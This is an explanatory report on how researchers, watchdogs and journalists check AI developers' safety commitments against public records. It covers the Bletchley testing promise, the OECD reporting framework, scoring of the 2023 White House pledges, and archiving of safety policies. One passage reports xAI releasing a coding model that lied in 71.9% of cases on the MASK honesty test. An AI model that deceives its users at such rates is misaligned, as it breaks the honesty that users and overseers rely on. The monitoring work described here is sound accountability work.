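# Monitoring AI developers' commitments and conduct through public records

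## Commitments, public records and the bodies that compare them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make promises about how they will build and release their systems. They make some to governments, write others into policies on their websites, and agree to others in contracts with customers, suppliers and investors. Academics, campaign groups, journalists and officials try to work out whether the companies keep them. Few of these outsiders can enter a developer's offices or read its internal files, so they rely on public records, meaning any document they can access, whether the company published it, filed it because a law required it, or a lawsuit made it public.

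In this field, a commitment is a company's stated promise that somebody could check. Conduct is what the company does. A monitor is any outside body that collects records to compare the two.

### What it costs to break a commitment

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge, such as those leading developers made to the White House in 2023, faces no penalty except embarrassment if somebody notices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can therefore sign and do nothing, do part of what it signed, or act in ways no outsider can verify. Under US law, a company that falsely tells its customers it is keeping a pledge may be committing a deceptive trade practice, but the offence is the false claim rather than the broken pledge.

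A company's own policy is even weaker in one respect, because the company can rewrite it. The most important policies here are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A developer that is about to miss its own standard can avoid breaking it by lowering it first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits this freedom by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

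Generally, only the other party to a contract can enforce its terms, by suing for damages or ending the agreement. If a developer breaks a term in its agreement with an army or a cloud provider, that party may prefer to renegotiate quietly, and outsiders often cannot read the contract.

A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agreed, and a public authority can fine the company or ask a court to order compliance. Enforcement still requires an authority with the staff and the will to bring a case.

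The sentence "We will test the model before release" can be a pledge at a summit, a policy on a website, a term in a procurement contract or a duty in a statute. A monitor who quotes it without saying where it appears leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

### Where the records come from

| Origin of the record | Who controls the content | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company publication | The company, which can also edit or delete it | Usually reputation; sometimes a consumer-protection or investor claim |
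| Legal filing | The company, within a form the law sets | Fines or investor lawsuits; prosecution for deliberate lies |
| Release on request | The agency holding the file, which decides what to black out | Little for the agency; a company that lied to the agency may have committed a crime |
| Court document | The parties and witnesses; a judge decides what stays sealed | Perjury charges for sworn testimony; for a lawyer's allegation, often no more than losing the point |
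| Archive copy | The company wrote the text; the archive fixes the date | The same as for the original |
| Outside observation | The observer | The observer's credibility, and possibly a defamation suit |

Developers' own publications include system cards, reports issued with a model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The most demanding legal filing is the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. If an S-1 contains a material falsehood, the company can owe investors damages even if nobody meant to deceive them. Other records become public on request, mostly through laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to listed exemptions. Agencies redact (remove) exempt passages and state the legal ground for doing so.

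The records in the table that carry the heaviest penalties for falsification are mostly about money, because lawmakers have protected investors and tax authorities longest. Developers have usually faced some of the lightest penalties for errors in system cards and frameworks, the documents most closely related to safety.

### From a promise to a finding

A monitor usually starts by collecting the commitment and any related documents, then saves dated copies. The monitor has to save them before contacting the company, because a web page can change the day after a reporter asks about it.

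Next the monitor turns the promise into a test, usually by writing indicators, which are narrow questions that a scorer can answer from documents. For example, "Will cooperate on safety testing" is too broad to score, so an indicator might be "Did the government's testers receive this model before its public release?" Wang and colleagues copied the text of each indicator word for word from the pledges, to stay as close as possible to what the companies had signed, and then tightened the scoring criteria wherever their scorers disagreed.

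The monitor then compares the company's promise with the record. The company should see the result first, since it may point to a document the monitor missed. Its answer, or its refusal to give one, also becomes a record. Next, the monitor publishes the result, ideally with the evidence attached so that others can redo the scoring. Finally, the monitor passes the result to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, legislature, court or large customer, because otherwise a broken pledge brings the company only brief bad publicity.

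### Four situations that look alike from outside

If a monitor finds no conclusive evidence that a developer let a government test its model, the developer may not have done so, or it may have done so without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues state that a zero in their scoring covers both cases, because it means only that their search found no sufficient documentation. They note that a company may have decent reasons for silence, such as not wanting to describe its defences against theft, or holding information that it has no authority to release alone.

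Published test results may also leave out which developers' models were tested. When Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, published its first results in May 2024, it called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the institute said the models came from "major labs" but did not say which ones. The *Fourth progress report* from the institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, describes the models as publicly available, so even with names the results would not have shown that any developer had given testers access to a model before release.

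Finally, the developer may have announced testing that never happened. In the company's own publications, this looks the same as a kept promise unless the company contradicts itself. Verifying the claim requires a source that the company does not control, such as a tester with access, an inspector or a witness under oath. Wang and colleagues deliberately used only what companies had published about themselves. That is fair to the companies, since each controls its own score, but it means a high score is evidence of good disclosure and only indirectly of good conduct.

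### The Bletchley testing promise

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models (New Statesman, 2023). That November he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain launched the institute that would test the models. According to later press accounts, four major developers had agreed to open their systems before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

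The wording of the promise would have made it hard to check from documents. In the summit text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. No company commits there to handing over a particular model, or to doing so by a given date. Ministers nonetheless spoke of an agreement, while a House of Commons committee wrote more cautiously of "the reported agreement". Without a text of that agreement, readers also can't tell when the promise fell due, and a developer that had launched nothing since November would not yet have had an opportunity to break it.

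The records of conduct would not have settled much either. A system card naming the institute as a tester would have been good evidence that testing took place, but a card that didn't mention the institute would not have shown whether it had tested the model. No law required the testing, so no company had to file anything about it. A lawsuit might have forced the release of the correspondence, but nobody had grounds to sue over a voluntary pledge. Archives hold only published material, and people using a finished model cannot tell who tested it before release.

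A request under Britain's freedom of information law was perhaps the best way to obtain documents, since the institute is part of a government department. But that law allows departments to withhold commercially sensitive material, and the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, had already described the choice of models as "highly commercially sensitive information". She was replying in the Commons on 17 April 2024 to the committee's chair, Greg Clark, who had asked whether the institute had received the models. She also said that testing was under way before and after deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). The remaining option was for a journalist to ask the people on either side of the handover.

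Clark's committee took up the report the following month. It asked the government to list the models tested before release, describe any changes that developers had made or declined to make, and name any developer that had refused access, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Ministers have mostly declined to give such detail. In January 2026 a member of parliament noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave much the same reply about xAI's Grok in February. Ministers seem more willing to discuss access when the news is good. In June one told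 the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The institute's testing later grew. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before and some after deployment, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Politico's finding therefore applies to the spring of 2024 and shouldn't be used to describe the years since.

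Individual cases remained unclear, however. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Fortune (2025) asked whether British or American government testers had examined it and got no answer, although Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models. A longer safety document, published on 28 April, mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson then told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute. This was accurate, but Google had shared it only after release. A reader who relied on the statement alone would have wrongly concluded that Google had given the institute access before release, as the Bletchley promise called for.

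The companies had been the obstacle to access until September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also describes a September letter in which the institute reported Anthropic's position that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In that letter an official tester named a model it had not received, which was close to what the committee had asked for in 2024.

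The episode also shows how an indicator can mislead. If companies are scored on whether the institute got the model before release, one that refuses access and one that withholds the model at its own government's request both get a "no". The commitment also remains voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to compel access, and that giving it this power would take legislation.

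### Who the monitors are and what they can demand

Academic teams are methodical and patient, but they have no special right to company information, so they rely on what companies publish. Watchdog nonprofits start from the same documents but can also campaign, complain to regulators and go to court. The activist group PauseAI, for instance, organised the lawmakers' letter about Gemini. Journalists can file records requests like anyone else, but their main advantage is that insiders talk to them, though readers usually cannot check what an unnamed source said.

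Regulators can go further and, within the limits of their statutes, demand documents, question staff and impose fines. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, though it is easily mistaken for one. It has technical experts and sees models that no academic sees, but developers give it that access by consent. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the heading "Testing without teeth" for this arrangement in its critique *Safety first?*.

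International bodies can offer developers a common reporting form, though they usually have neither a regulator's powers nor a tester's access. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the main example. In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, turns the code's 11 actions into structured questions on matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organisations that choose to take part write their own answers. The first round produced 25 reports. A second version, launched in May 2026, simplified the form for small firms and separated the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies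 that build on or deploy them.

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, and states that it does not review, screen, verify or redact reports before publication. Taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code, so the reports are self-disclosure only. Participants range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to a preparatory school in Korea. The reports are useful to a monitor because many companies answer similar questions on known dates, which makes a changed or missing answer easy to notice.

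The promise to report under the framework is unusually easy to check, because a company can keep it only by publishing a report. When it launched the second version, OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, including Amazon and Mistral AI. By 19 November, its public register held 35 reports from 2026, none of them from either company. Amazon's latest report dated from October 2025. The OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis and had set 1 September only as the cut-off for its next analysis, so the two companies are better described as late than as in breach.

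## Scoring companies on the 2023 White House commitments

The pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have a published text, unlike the testing promise at Bletchley, so a monitor can check them clause by clause. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 companies that signed. Seven signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in July 2024.

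### From eight commitments to 30 questions

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, adapting the method of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness. They gave each of 16 companies one point or zero on every indicator, making 480 decisions in total.

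| Commitment | Indicators | Points the companies earned |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 34 of 64 (53%) |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 59 of 64 (92%) |
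| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 72 of 112 (64%) |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

In the commitment on societal risks, for example, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance research on AI safety, improve privacy and protect children, and the researchers made each promise a separate indicator. Whether a company "empowers" a team is too vague to score, so they required the company to name a trust and safety team and its documents to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google passed because its team reviews products before launch. Inflection, which makes the chatbot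 Pi, passed because its safety team can block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed, including OpenAI, which had a Safety and Security Committee but, as far as the scorers could find, no trust and safety team.

The title of the same commitment mentions research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, but no indicator covers such research. Adobe had published research on fairness but got no point, because the scorers did not count fairness as AI safety research.

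In the commitment on reporting flaws, companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report them, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues score the two options separately, so a company that did exactly what it promised could get half marks. Inflection lost a point for not adding AI to an existing programme, although it didn't have one. If either option had been enough, eight of the 16 companies would have passed, raising the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

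### The search and the scoring

The researchers first collected each company's main documents by hand, including blog posts, technical reports, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks. They then used a script to query Perplexity, a search service built on language models, about each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. Each query asked for links and a description of what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. The researchers reviewed the linked pages themselves, using the tool only to supplement their own search, and compiled the sources for every pair. They acknowledge that the collection is incomplete, partly because companies remove old pages or bury them several layers deep.

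The researchers set a cut-off of 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship on that date, such as OpenAI's o1. They applied neither rule perfectly. Their reference list gives access dates in May 2025 for several web pages, which may have changed after the cut-off. It also lists Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 early in 2024.

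Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and so missed some useful evidence. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, one of them for expanding its programme to cover model issues, and cited a company document from 2023. Unless the programme changed in between, one of these accounts is wrong, and a scorer who had read the article would have known to check.

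Press reports can also help explain why a company received no point. Meta got none for red-teaming the full list of risks, because the scorers found no evidence that it tested whether its models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, though it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor.

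Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. The authors call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. When about half the answers are yes, two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A gap of one or two points between companies therefore doesn't mean much. The authors attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the pledges and uneven documentation.

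The paper doesn't mention giving companies a chance to see their scores and object before publication. The researchers published a justification for every score, so a company could still dispute one afterwards. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had already contacted the seven original signatories directly for the first anniversary of the pledges, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers.

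### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). It had the least time to comply, since the White House announced its signature on 26 July 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), five months before the cut-off. Apple scored none of the four points available for helping users recognise AI-generated content. It had said it would label AI images in their metadata, but the scorers found no evidence that it had started.

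The companies' mean score was 53.3%, according to the results section of the conference version, published in October 2025. This matches the full table of scores in the longer September preprint, which adds up to 256 of 480 points. The mean also appears as 54% in the conference paper's abstract and as 52% in the preprint.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned each of them two points for sharing information, which explains at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, at 69% compared with 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business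 better.

These scores don't show that the pledges changed what companies did, since some points rest on sources older than the pledges. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and Meta's points for education and for work on society's challenges rest on sources from 2022.

The total also includes 36 points that companies got for promises that did not apply to them. Eight companies whose flagship products generated no audio or images received all four points for labelling such content, and Amazon received one because its flagship produced no audio. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, received another three for weight security because the scorers did not consider it a frontier developer, so half of its 14 points came from promises that did not apply to it. If the scorers had dropped the inapplicable questions instead, the overall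 mean would have been just under 50%.

### What silence does to the average

Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. According to the abstract, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Each company could earn one point on each of three indicators, so 17% is eight points out of a possible 48. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each.

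The published table has 11 points, or 23%, and only ten companies at zero. Palantir's three automatic points account for the whole difference. The paper uses both counts, and its results section combines the 23% average with the count of 11 companies at zero.

If every company with a zero on one of these indicators was protecting its weights as promised but hadn't published the evidence, publishing it would raise the overall mean to 61.0%. If Palantir starts at zero, the companies would gain 40 points and the mean would rise by 8.3 percentage points, from 52.7%. If Palantir keeps its automatic points, they would gain 37 and the mean would rise by 7.7 percentage points, from 53.3%. Individual scores could move further, since each point is worth 3.3% of a company's total. Meta would go from 67% to 77%, and Apple from 13% to 23%.

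The companies that scored zero probably did not all comply fully without saying so publicly. But some of the zeros may reflect the pledge's scope rather than secrecy or neglect. The pledge covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI had published the weights of the scored models. For these companies, the pledge could apply only before those models' release, or to other models.

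### Whether companies should lose points for saying nothing

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and that describing security measures in full could weaken them. They still think it appropriate to score companies on disclosure, because the pledges were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or business, and cite as evidence that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators.

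Companies can say something about their security publicly, but what they say may not be worth much. Anthropic got its point for detecting insider threats because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme, and another company might earn the same point with one sentence. Such a statement is of little use to a thief, but it also gives outsiders little reason to believe that the programme works.

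The paper concedes more than it needs to about publication, because the red-teaming commitment also commits companies to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures". Red-teaming and public reporting account for ten of the 30 indicators, and on those ten, a company that published nothing broke part of its promise. The 16 companies earned 56% of the available points on these indicators and 46% on the other 20, leaving out promises that did not apply. The lack of a duty to publish elsewhere may explain some of the low scores, but companies also missed 44% of the points where they had that duty.

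Some zeros come from criteria stricter than the pledge. Microsoft published safety tests for its Phi-4 model but got no point for reporting safety evaluations, because it gave no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Companies pledged to report results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

The pledges also differed in which models they covered. In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A July signatory with a weaker flagship model could therefore argue that it owed no report on that model. In the White House's September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), such commitments instead applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

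A low score on red-teaming or public reporting is therefore fairly good evidence that a company fell short of its pledge, provided the pledge covered its flagship model. A zero on any of the other 20 indicators mostly shows that outsiders have no evidence to judge by.

### What the authors would change

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the pledges. Two of their three recommendations are that commitments should be precise about both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that they should be targeted at particular companies or a particular role in the supply chain. According to the September text, companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, but it gave them all the same list of commitments. A separate set of White House pledges in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, was better targeted because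 it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

The paper's last recommendation is that commitments allow public verification, for example by requiring each company to report, six months after signing, what it has done about each promise. Of the recommendations, this one would probably help monitors the most, since they could spot a missing report as easily as they can under the OECD's framework. The paper praises Anthropic's web page listing its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

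Reports of this kind would still need checking. Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims companies made about their own compliance. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the scorers wanted evidence that it had shared more than was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

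### Reading the scores now

The scores describe companies at the end of 2024, when it was already unclear how seriously the signatories still took the pledges. After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, the news site FedScoop reported that only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to them. Trump later revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the pledges, which companies had said they intended to keep until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 now covers some of those issues in California, but the pledges do not specify whether a state law would be enough.

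No one appears to have rescored the 16 companies since. Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and compiled sources under an open licence, so another team could repeat the scoring. That team would have to gather most of the evidence again, because developers have replaced most of the models in the study and may have edited or removed the pages that described them.

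## Archiving safety policies and spotting changes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025. Like a pledge to report to the OECD, this promise is easy to check when it falls due. Later changes are harder to spot, because a monitor who has not kept the old text may never notice that a company has rewritten its framework.

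### What the companies promised at Seoul

The original signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the British government added more organisations to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), without naming them in the page's update log. The original list survives in a copy that AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and policies, collected under the same title in September 2024.

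The pledge commits companies to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. In the fourth of its eight numbered paragraphs, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

In the seventh paragraph, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. Companies should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but outsiders usually cannot see whether they did.

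The introduction to the pledge allows companies to change their approaches, provided they disclose the changes and their reasons in public updates. A company that makes a substantial change to its framework without disclosing it therefore breaks the pledge, even if the new text is just as strict.

### The February 2025 grades and the lists since

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog nonprofit, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline. The group divided the pledge into components, looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met every one, and gave each company a letter grade. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, missed at least one component. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

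The grades combine a factual check with an opinion about how good each policy was. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has a narrower scope. It lists which companies have published a framework and which have not. In March 2025 it listed seven signatories that had not published one. Meta was not among them, so its failure on the Midas Project's tracker must have been due to what its framework contained.

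By December 2025, METR had removed only Nvidia from the seven. It also noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework was about AI on devices. By then 20 companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. Inflection, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute still had no published framework ten months after the deadline.

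METR's list of published frameworks shows only that those documents exist. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

At least two of these efforts continued into 2026. METR was still updating its index, *Published company policies*, but was running behind. A June 2026 copy lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect that April, although Anthropic had already issued versions 3.2 and 3.3. The Midas Project's other site, Watchtower, records changes to companies' policies and violations of them, and had new entries in 2026. AI Lab Watch, which scored companies on their safety practices, was largely one researcher's project. Its scores, like the Seoul grades, are best cited with their date.

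### How an archive notices a new version

The Open Terms Archive project uses software to record the terms of online services. A contributor chooses a document, such as a chatbot's privacy policy, and writes a short file that gives its address and identifies the part of the page containing the text. The software fetches the page twice a day and saves it as received. It then strips out the menus, banners and code so that a new cookie notice is not mistaken for a change of policy.

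If the remaining text differs from the last stored version, the software saves it as a new, dated version. Anyone can compare the two to see which words the company added or removed. Someone still has to judge whether a change matters, and the project asks volunteers to write memos explaining significant changes to users.

The current generative-AI collection tracks 56 documents from 12 services. It started on 11 November 2025 and runs on a server in Bremen. An older collection tracked 141 documents from 48 services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, began it in September 2023 to study how services responded to draft AI laws. Volunteers took over when the research project ended, and tracking stopped on 1 December 2025, according to Open Terms Archive. At least 36 of the 48 services are missing from the current collection. The old versions of their documents remain useful,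 but a researcher studying one of those services in 2026 would need another source for later versions.

### What automated collection misses

When a company deletes a page, the archive keeps the last copy, but the software cannot determine whether the company has withdrawn the policy or moved it. A redesign can have the same effect if the text is no longer in the place specified in the contributor's file. Open Terms Archive lists "restore failing terms" among the jobs it needs volunteers for.

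Tracking software can miss a policy change, without reporting an error, when a developer publishes the new version at a new address. Anthropic issues each version of its scaling policy as a new PDF at a new address. A tracker that watched only the file for version 2.2 would keep fetching the same text and never record a change, so it also has to watch the page where Anthropic lists the versions.

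Some documents are available only to customers with an account. Archiving software without an account receives a login page, which it may save as the latest version of the policy. Other sites block automated visitors, and a company's terms may forbid automated copying, which raises legal questions. A volunteer can save such pages by hand, but rarely as often as software could.

A server in Bremen receives the version of a page that the company shows to visitors in Germany, which may differ from what an American sees. The archive will also miss any change that the company makes and reverses between the server's visits.

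### Anthropic's pause promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

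If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. Anthropic also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

The promise was weaker than it sounds. Anthropic had not yet defined the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, though it committed to defining them before training or deploying a model that needed them. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor posed a serious risk to the world by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

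Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if the required security is not ready | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required of Anthropic, with an exception for reckless competitors | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
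| Regular reporting | Summaries of safety reports when a model is deployed | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than the basic safeguards | No equivalent promise |
| Publishing a new version | Before the changes take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

The promises to delay are now in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. In that case, Anthropic would delay until it matched their protections.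 For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, yet Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to plan for.

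In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its thresholds proved harder to apply than expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the next safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

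These are serious arguments, and the third is hard to dismiss, but they would also be convenient for any company that wanted to keep building. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a real drawback of the old approach is that a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy.

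The documents also show why a monitor needs the old text. The changelog in version 3.0 describes the update only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which discusses the reasons at length but never mentions pausing. Anthropic's list of versions offers marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been almost unreadable. Version 3.0 also describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. A reader who had kept version 2.2 could see from its footnote about competitors that this was not quite true.

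Anthropic has kept revising the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more versions between April and July.

### Recording the old promise and its replacement

The documents give no sign that Anthropic broke its promise to pause. It introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in version 3.0 it commits to maintaining or improving them. Version 2.2 also allowed the company to change the policy with its board's approval. A tracker that recorded only breaches would therefore miss the removal of one of the industry's best-known promises, as would a tracker that showed only each company's current policy.

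Some people had understood the promise as one Anthropic could not simply replace. One commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Such conversations are mostly private, so a monitor can rarely check them. Still, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the pause as a commitment Anthropic made in the first version and kept in the later ones.

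However, counting every replacement as a breach would penalise companies for making specific promises, since vague policies seldom need replacing. It would also put Anthropic's announced revision in the same category as what xAI did in August 2025. According to Gallagher, xAI's new framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Software comparing versions of the framework would not have detected this, because xAI had not changed the text.

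The timing of a policy change can matter as much as its wording. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. It explained in the changelog that the threats in question did not require such protection. That may well be right, but the company made its standard easier to meet just before it applied, and a monitor can see this only by comparing the dates of the edit and the activation.

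A useful tracker entry would contain the old and new texts, the date of the change and the company's reasons for it. It would also show whether the old promise had come due and, if so, whether the company had kept it.

The entry should also note any other pledge that the change affects. Anthropic stated in version 2.2 that its policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 has no such statement. Anthropic did publish its reasons for the change, as signatories pledged to do when they change their approach. It is much less clear whether a promise to delay that depends on competitors still satisfies the pledge's fourth paragraph, which has no exception for competitors.

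### Inferring unpublished rules from refusals

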